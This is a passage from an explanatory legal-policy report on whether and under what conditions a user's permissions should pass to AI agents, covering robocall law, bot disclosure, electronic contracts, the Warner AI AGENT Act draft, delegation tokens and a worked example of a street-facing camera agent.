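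Federal trial courts no longer have to follow that ruling. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held 6–3 that they must interpret such statutes themselves, while giving the agency's view "appropriate respect", according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*. JD Supra reports that the Fifth Circuit has used this freedom to reject the FCC's rule that telemarketers need written consent for artificial-voice calls to mobile phones. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke expects challenges to the AI ruling too, since a voice generated from a real person's may not be obviously artificial.

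Even so, the FCC's conclusion will probably survive because it stays close to the statute's wording. TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) concedes that a live AI conversation may not be "prerecorded", but says no one can plausibly deny that an AI voice is "artificial". The Ninth Circuit had also described artificial voices as including AI-generated ones, in a 2023 case that the FCC cited. The Seventh Circuit narrowed another part of the statute in a July 2026 case about text messages, but according to Holland & Knight (2026), the ruling did not affect claims about artificial voices.

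The FCC itself may be the bigger threat to the rule. Club for Growth, a conservative group, has asked it to allow political calls to mobile phones without consent, including calls with AI voices. Rouzer warned in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (2026) that this could spread deepfakes of familiar voices. The FCC was still considering the request in early October, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

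Two other decisions limit when the rule applies. In *Howard v. Republican National Committee* (January 2026), the Ninth Circuit held that it applies only when a call begins with an artificial or prerecorded voice. Congress wanted to spare people the nuisance of picking up the phone and hearing a robot, as Backman and Taub (2026) explain in *“You Had Me at Hello”–Not at Playback*. A user who says hello herself and then lets her agent take over might therefore avoid the rule. In 2022, a federal judge in California held that a chatbot's text messages do not count as an artificial voice, as JD Supra reports, so an agent may need consent to ask a question aloud on a call but not to ask it by text.

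### Eighty restaurants

The statute was written with telemarketers in mind. Law firms that allegedly used AI calls to find clients, and now face a proposed class action in Texas (Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls*), closely resemble telemarketers, but a diner whose agent calls 80 restaurants to ask about nuts, much like the agent in Bhatt's report, does not.

Her liability depends on whether the restaurants answer on landlines or mobiles, which she has no reason to know. The list of protected lines includes mobile phones but not ordinary business landlines, so the agent needs nobody's consent to speak on those landlines. But if all 80 owners answer on their mobiles and none has consented, she could owe $40,000 for asking a question that she could lawfully have asked in her own voice. The owners published their numbers for diners to call, so they arguably consented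 to be called, but it is less clear that they expressly consented to an artificial voice. Congress told the FCC to consider rules that would let businesses avoid artificial-voice calls, so it recognized that businesses, not only households, might object to them.

It is also unclear who counts as the caller. Troutman Pepper Locke expects defendants to contest that question more often now that the FCC's views carry less weight. If judges followed the reasoning of the Perplexity case, they would treat the diner as the caller and the agent as a tool she used, like a telephone. That seems harsh on the diner, since the provider chose the voice and is better placed to know the law.

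None of these rules addresses the number of calls, which would probably bother the restaurants most. Suppose a diner used to ring two places before choosing one, and her agent now rings 80. If every diner did this, restaurants would receive 40 times as many calls, even if each one were polite, brief and honest. The TCPA forbids using an automatic dialling system to tie up several lines of a business at once, but it defines such a system by its use of a random or sequential number generator, which an agent working through a list of nearby restaurants doesn't need.

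### Admitting to being a machine

Bot-disclosure laws let a machine take part in a conversation as long as it does not pass for a human. California's law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Utah requires businesses to tell consumers they are dealing with AI if they clearly ask. A 2025 Maine law requires businesses to tell consumers they are dealing with a chatbot if a reasonable person might take it for a human.

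These laws would do little for a waiter who answers a call from the diner's agent. California's covers only online communication, and the agent is not trying to sell anything. Utah's and Maine's are written for businesses that use machines to deal with human customers, but here the customer is the one using the machine. The EU's AI Act fits better. Since August 2026, it has required providers to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. A waiter in Paris should therefore know that the caller is an AI, whoever is using it.

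American rules on artificial voices instead require the caller to identify, at the start of a message, the business, individual or other entity responsible for the call. An agent asking a restaurant about nuts might therefore have to give the diner's name, although she could have asked without giving it. The restaurant has little use for her name, but might well want to know that it is talking to software, which could misunderstand an answer about an allergy. The FCC later proposed transparency requirements specifically for AI-generated calls.

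### Contracts that software may make

Legislators decided more than 25 years ago that machines could make contracts for people. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that can start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. West Virginia's version of the main provision, *Automated transaction*, allows two such programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. E-SIGN, a federal statute of 2000, prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

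The model law's drafters were mostly thinking of programs that followed fixed instructions. But in their official comments, they anticipated that AI might one day let electronic agents act autonomously, and suggested that courts could then interpret the definition of "electronic agent" to include such systems. So when a shopper's agent orders a kettle, neither the shopper nor the shop can escape the sale just because software placed the order.

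This is the strongest support for inheritance in existing legislation, but the statutes only remove one objection to a contract. They do not oblige a shop to deal with an agent. They also exclude wills, which leaves the most personal documents to the person concerned.

They may also treat the user harshly. Under the model law, a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 can sometimes cancel if the shop's software gave her no chance to correct the mistake. This rule covers errors that individuals make when dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. If her own agent misreads her request and orders 11 kettles, no individual has made an error, so she may have to rely on the shop's returns policy or a claim against the agent's provider. In California, since January 2026, people who develop or use AI cannot defend themselves in court by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

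### The harm or the machine?

These rules suggest that lawmakers usually withhold a permission from machines to prevent a specific harm, not simply because a machine is acting. If this is right, a human helper who could cause the same harm should face the same restriction.

| Act | Person herself | Human helper | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting in a US public election | Yes | No | No |
| Getting round a ticket limit | No | No | No |
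| Ordering a kettle | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the shop allows agents |
| Ringing a stranger's mobile with a question | Yes | Yes | Only with the stranger's consent |
| Giving therapy in Illinois | With a licence | With a licence | No |
| Rejecting a tenant in the EU | Yes | Yes | Not alone, with some exceptions |

The claim works for votes, tickets and kettles. Calling a stranger's mobile is harder to classify. Congress had a harm in mind, since it found in 1991 that people considered automated calls a nuisance whatever their content. An artificial voice was then a reliable sign that somebody was calling thousands of people. It is a poor sign now, because a diner's agent may make a single call that a restaurant is happy to take. The rule is meant to prevent a harm, but because it applies to machines, it also restricts those that cause none.

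Illinois went further in August 2025, when it barred AI from conducting therapy. A licensed therapist there may use AI for paperwork but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with her clients, even under her supervision. Legislators were worried about a specific harm, that chatbots would give dangerous advice to vulnerable people. But they made no exception for software that proves to be safe, so for now the ban applies to AI however well it performs. Oregon's 2025 law forbidding AI agents to call themselves nurses is easier to reconcile with the claim, because untrained humans may not use the title either.

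The clearest counterexample is the GDPR, which generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A landlord may reject an applicant himself or leave the choice to a human letting agent, but he may not normally leave it entirely to software. The rule is partly meant to prevent errors, but using an error-free program would still break it. It also reflects the idea that someone facing a serious decision should be able to put her case to a human being. In 2025, Illinois similarly barred community colleges from using AI as the only teacher of a course.

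In these exceptions, unlike in the rules on tickets and calls, the person who wants to use the machine owes something to the tenant, client or student, and part of what they owe may be human attention. A diner doesn't owe that to the waiter who answers a question about nuts. Someone who wants to keep machines out of an ordinary purchase or enquiry therefore needs to identify a harm, while a therapist's client can object simply to being dealt with by a machine.

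## What conditions could decide when a permission passes to an agent?

Lawmakers have mostly dealt with machines one activity at a time, such as ticket sales, phone calls or therapy. A general rule for when a permission passes to an agent could take one of three forms.

Under full inheritance, an agent may do whatever its principal may lawfully do. Clearview relied on this rule when it collected public photographs, and the Pentagon's demand to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" would have applied it to a government. The rule is easy to follow because a user who knows her own rights also knows her agent's. But it also permits year-long logs simply because the law doesn't address them.

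Under the opposite rule, a permission passes to an agent only if the affected party consents. Amazon defends this rule for its shop, and Judge Chesney applied it when she barred Perplexity's agents. California's law on recording calls and Illinois's law on faceprints similarly require consent from the people recorded or scanned. The rule protects those who never chose to deal with an agent, but it also gives each of them a veto. A shop can use the veto to protect its advertising, and on a busy street the rule amounts to a ban because an agent can't get consent from every passer-by.

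A compromise is to let the permission pass if the agent meets certain conditions. Pattison and colleagues do this with three principles for websites, and Wu does it by limiting an agent to its user's purpose.

### A model of who should decide

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) make an economic case for putting conditions on when a permission passes to an agent. They define a delegation right as a user's right to have software use her account in her name. The software can do only what she could do herself, and she can revoke the right at any time.

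In their model, a user, an agent's provider and a platform each invest before they bargain over the proceeds. The user sets up her tasks, the provider adapts its agent to the platform, and the platform builds its logins and fraud checks. None can recover this investment if the bargaining fails. Each party's share is its Shapley value, the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join.

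The legal rule matters because it determines what the user and provider could achieve without the platform. Under platform control they could achieve nothing, because the platform can block the agent. They expect the platform to use the threat of blocking to take much of the value, so they invest less, a problem economists call hold-up. Under user control they can carry on without the platform's cooperation, which strengthens their bargaining position and encourages them to invest. But the provider gains only part of the benefit of making its agent safer, so it spends too little on preventing harm to others.

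Zhang and Xu's third option is certified delegation, in which a certifier sets a maximum level of risk. An agent that stays within that limit gets the protection of user control, while the platform may still block any agent that doesn't.

In their main simulation, *u*, *a* and *p* stand for what the user, agent provider and platform invest:

- The three together produce 10 × *u*^0.20 × *a*^0.30 × *p*^0.25.
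- The user and provider alone produce 2.5 × *u*^0.20 × *a*^0.30 under user control, and nothing under platform control.
- Harm costs 0.15 ÷ (1 + 2*a*), so it falls as the provider invests more.
- The investments cost 0.5*u*², 0.6*a*² and 0.4*p*².

The best certification standard in this simulation limits the cost of harm to 0.0305, which requires the provider to invest at least 1.96. Welfare, which is the value produced minus harm and investment costs, is at most 10.90.

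| Rule | Provider's investment | Welfare | Shortfall from the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform control | 1.01 | 8.78 | 19.5% |
| User control | 1.08 | 8.99 | 17.5% |
| Certified delegation | 1.96 | 9.86 | 9.5% |

These results are illustrative because Zhang and Xu chose the parameters to show how the model works and did not estimate them from any real platform. Certification beat both other rules in 13 of the 14 variants they tried.

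The size of the gain is less convincing than the argument about incentives. The model uses one number for everything the provider invests, so money spent on safety also makes the agent better at its job. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. Certification nearly doubles the provider's investment, and most of the gain comes from the extra output. Zhang and Xu also concede that providers might not choose to meet the best standard without subsidies or similar help.

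These figures set the cost of certification at zero, the only value at which the published formulas reproduce the welfare totals. If certifying agents cost more than 0.87, about a tenth of the welfare that user control produces, user control would be the better rule.

The simulation is also a poor guide to the window camera. Harm can never reduce welfare by more than 0.15, and total welfare is about 9, so bystanders barely affect the result. They also take no part in the bargaining, and the harm to a neighbour's privacy counts only as a loss that the user, provider and platform divide among themselves.

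### Senator Warner's bill

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on 29 June 2026. It would let people appoint an agent to shop, post and manage their settings on large online platforms "on the same terms as a user". A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The agent would get no greater access than its user has. The user's permission would pass to the agent by statute, so Amazon could no longer block an agent like Muse merely because it is an agent.

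The conditions apply mostly to the agent and its provider. The provider must register with the FTC. The agent may not act against its user's interests or pass her authority to another company's AI without her specific approval. It must keep records of what it does and show them to her on request. It may collect and use personal data only as needed for the task, and never for advertising, profiling or sale. She cannot waive these duties, even by agreeing to the provider's terms.

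Platforms could still set security standards, but if one refused an agent for failing them, it would have to explain why to the FTC and to the agent's provider, which could fix the problem or appeal. Platforms could also set reasonable limits on the number of requests and charge for any extra ones in proportion to the cost and risk. An agent that compares three kettles would inherit its user's access for free. One that checks every kettle each hour might have to pay. Limits and fees seem a better way to handle scale than deciding whether the hourly agent is doing the same thing as a shopper.

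Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, hopes that truly independent agents could offset the power of platforms, for example by helping people avoid manipulative designs. But Senator Warner's bill leaves large gaps. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that it does not settle when an agent's acts bind its user or who pays when an agent makes a mistake. The bill also assumes that agents will use a separate interface built for them, and does not address agents that control the user's own browser, as Perplexity's Assistant does.

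Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, and the U.S. Senate referred it to its commerce committee. It does not appear to have advanced by early December 2026.

### Proving who sent the agent

Conditions like Warner's work only if a website can tell whose agent is visiting and what its user allowed. Many people now give an agent their password. A service may then be unable to distinguish the agent from the person, according to *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The agent can also access everything the password opens, even if the person wanted it only to fetch a bill.

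Many websites already use a standard called OAuth, which lets a calendar app, for example, read someone's airline bookings without receiving their password. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and delegates to only one program. But an agent may work while its user is asleep and pass part of the job to another agent.

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose extending OAuth and a related login standard with three digital tokens. One identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The user signs the third, which states what the agent may do and when its authority expires. A shopper could sign a token that allows her agent to buy one kettle for under $40 by Friday. The shop could then check that it is dealing with an AI agent acting for a particular person, and that she authorized the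 purchase.

Instructions in ordinary language are too vague for a computer to enforce reliably. South and colleagues suggest that a model translate them into exact rules about which files, accounts or sites the agent may use, and that the user review those rules. Ordinary software would enforce them, so they would hold even if somebody tricked the agent. But the user may miss a mistake in the translation. NIST also warns that people who get too many requests for approval start clicking "allow" without reading them.

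*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), another proposal, covers agents that delegate to other agents. At each step, the delegator must not pass on more permission than they have. This limits what an agent can inherit permission to open or do, but not how often. By itself, it would not stop an agent from opening a permitted page every minute for a year.

NIST's work on agent identity is still at an early stage. Its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper in February 2026, which drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference notice *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Booth (2026) continued the agency's series on the subject in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST was still seeking comments in November and had not decided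 whether to build a demonstration.

Even a perfect token would prove only what the user authorized. It could show that a shopper let her agent open her order history, but not that the provider later deleted the screenshot. A token also wouldn't help the camera agent on the street, where it has nobody to show one to.

### Turning the court cases into conditions

Judges have given several reasons for treating a device differently from a person, and each suggests a condition that an agent could meet.

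| What concerned the courts | Possible condition | What someone outside can check |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A limit on requests, or on people identified | A website can count requests, but a passer-by cannot count faces |
| Memory | A date for deleting records | Almost nothing without an audit |
| Aggregation | Use only for a stated purpose | Almost nothing without the agent's logs |
| The provider's own use | A design that stops the provider from reading the data | An engineer can test the design if the provider allows it |
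| Secret observation | A notice to the people observed | Anyone can see the notice, but not whether it is complete |

Websites can check far more of these conditions than people on the street can. A shop's servers count every request, and the shop can slow down or block an agent that exceeds its limit. A neighbour cannot tell whether a camera across the road stores anything, and she cannot block it. The conditions that matter most to her therefore need either an auditor or a design that makes misuse impossible.

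A limit on scale has to apply to each user, not each agent, so agents would have to reveal whom they work for. The right limit also depends on the activity. For example, a camera agent restricted to one hour a day would have little chance of catching a burglar.

Deletion has to cover the agent's conclusions as well as its recordings. An agent could erase its video every night and still keep a short note that the neighbour came home after ten on 14 evenings in March, which would reveal more than most of the video.

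Purpose limits are the hardest to enforce because the same record can serve many purposes. South and colleagues suggest giving an agent separate credentials for its user's work and private life, so that services can refuse to let it use work documents to fill in a personal form. That works where a service controls access to the information, but not once the resident's agent has the footage on her own computer.

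A barrier against the provider is more practical. An agent that analyses video entirely on the resident's own device could offer protection similar to the password in *Gutierrez v. Converse*. The provider would not get the log, but the resident could still misuse it.

Notices take little effort to provide but can easily mislead, as the light on Meta's glasses shows. If a sign under the window said only "camera in use", the neighbour would not know that her evenings were being logged.

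### The window camera in numbers

Suppose the resident watches the street for one hour a day, or 365 hours a year. Her camera agent watches for all 8,760 hours, 24 times as long. If 20 people pass in an average hour, she sees 7,300 people pass in a year and the agent sees 175,200. The agent can also compare every event with every other, and its observations contain about 576 times as many pairs of events as hers.

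The difference between what a resident and an agent see of one neighbour depends on the hour. Suppose the neighbour comes home every evening between six and midnight, with all times equally likely. Over a year, a resident who watches from six to seven sees about 61 of the neighbour's 365 arrivals, and none after ten. The agent sees all 365, including about 122 after ten.

In the simplest version, the agent watches all year, alerts the resident if somebody tries her door, and stores nothing. In the second, it keeps a year's log without names, with entries such as "woman in red coat, 10.40 p.m." In the third, it adds names to the log.

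The table applies several legal tests to each version. The tests for police searches apply to a resident only by analogy, and a "no" for the police would normally mean they need a warrant.

| Test | One hour a day by eye | Agent, nothing stored | Year's log, no names | Names added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could anyone on the street see it? | Yes, allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Does watching last too long? | Allowed | Probably no | Probably no | Probably no |
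| Does it cost a tenth or less of human watching? | Allowed | No | No | No |
| Can the user look back at anyone? | Allowed | Allowed | Probably no | No |
| European data protection law | Allowed | Unclear | Only with a legal ground | Only with a stronger justification |
| Illinois law on faceprints | Allowed | Allowed without faceprints | Allowed without faceprints | Only with written releases, if it uses faceprints |

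The result of the test of what anyone could see never clearly changes, because everything happens on a public pavement. It would change if the camera pointed through a kitchen window, even if the recording were very short.

Tests based on duration and cost can prevent a permission from passing even before the agent has stored anything. The four weeks of tracking that Justice Alito found too long in *Jones* come to 672 hours. The camera would watch for that long in four weeks, while the resident would need almost two years. But Alito was considering a tracker that followed one car everywhere, and the court in *Tuggle* allowed much longer recording by fixed cameras. Under the cost test, the permission does not pass if the agent costs far less than paying somebody to watch, as such software usually does.

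On the broader reading of *Chatrie*, which focuses on what a technology makes possible, the answer depends on whether the observations are stored. The resident needs a log to find out in June what the neighbour did in March, and the log lets her answer questions she hadn't thought of at the time. A judge who read the decision narrowly might still allow the log, because a single camera loses sight of people at the corner. European law also treats the resident differently at about the point where storage begins, and after the Ryneš case, deleting the log quickly would not take her outside that law.

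The Illinois law changes the outcome only when names or categories depend on faceprints. If the resident recognizes the woman in the red coat and types in her name, the law does not apply, even though a reader can learn just as much from the log.

A limit on storage seems the best single condition for this camera, because storage creates most of the difference between the agent and a person at a window. A seven-day limit would leave 168 hours to search instead of 8,760, and seven of the neighbour's arrivals instead of 365. But any single condition fails in some cases. A violent man could ask an agent to alert him whenever his former partner leaves her house. The agent could do this without storing anything, so only a limit on what the camera may be used for would forbid it.

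### What could go wrong with conditions

Certification may favour large companies. If it cost $200,000, a provider with ten million users would pay two cents per user, while one with a thousand users would pay $200 per user. Zhang and Xu's model predicts that only providers with low compliance costs will seek certification, which could exclude careful small companies as well as careless ones. They warn that a standard can become a barrier to entry if it is unnecessarily expensive or if platforms control it without review.

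Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) presents the AI AGENT Act as a way to open digital markets to competition. The draft lets the FTC accept a provider's own declaration of compliance, which would keep the cost of entry down. But it also counts someone who runs an agent only for herself as a provider, so she would have to register with a federal agency before her agent could use the access the bill creates to her own account. Exempting her would be sensible, since she has no other users to protect, as long as her agent followed the same limits on requests.

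The draft bars the FTC from recognizing a certifier that gets most of its income from any single provider or platform, but would allow one that depended on three of the largest companies. Zhang and Xu prefer independent certifiers under public oversight, because platforms have a conflict of interest and government agencies may update their standards too slowly.

Identification creates a different problem for people who want to read anonymously. South and colleagues acknowledge that a company that checks agents' identities could track them across sites and profile their users. Like Pattison and colleagues, they point to credentials that need not reveal the user's name, but a site could still refuse everyone who declined to show one. It would be better to require identification only for accounts, purchases and unusually heavy use, and not for reading public pages. South and colleagues see no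 need for special authorization when an agent only searches the web.

Conditions can also leave users unsure what is allowed. A rule that restrictions must be "proportionate", or that an agent may keep data for a "reasonable" time, lets a court reach a fair result but gives the resident little guidance when she sets up her camera. Fixed numbers would be clearer. For example, a legislature could say that a household complies if it deletes its footage within seven days and uses no face recognition, and require a specific justification for anything more. Seven days would be somewhat arbitrary, and a burglary victim who returned from a two-week holiday might find the evidence gone. But the resident would know the rule in advance, and the provider could make it the default setting.
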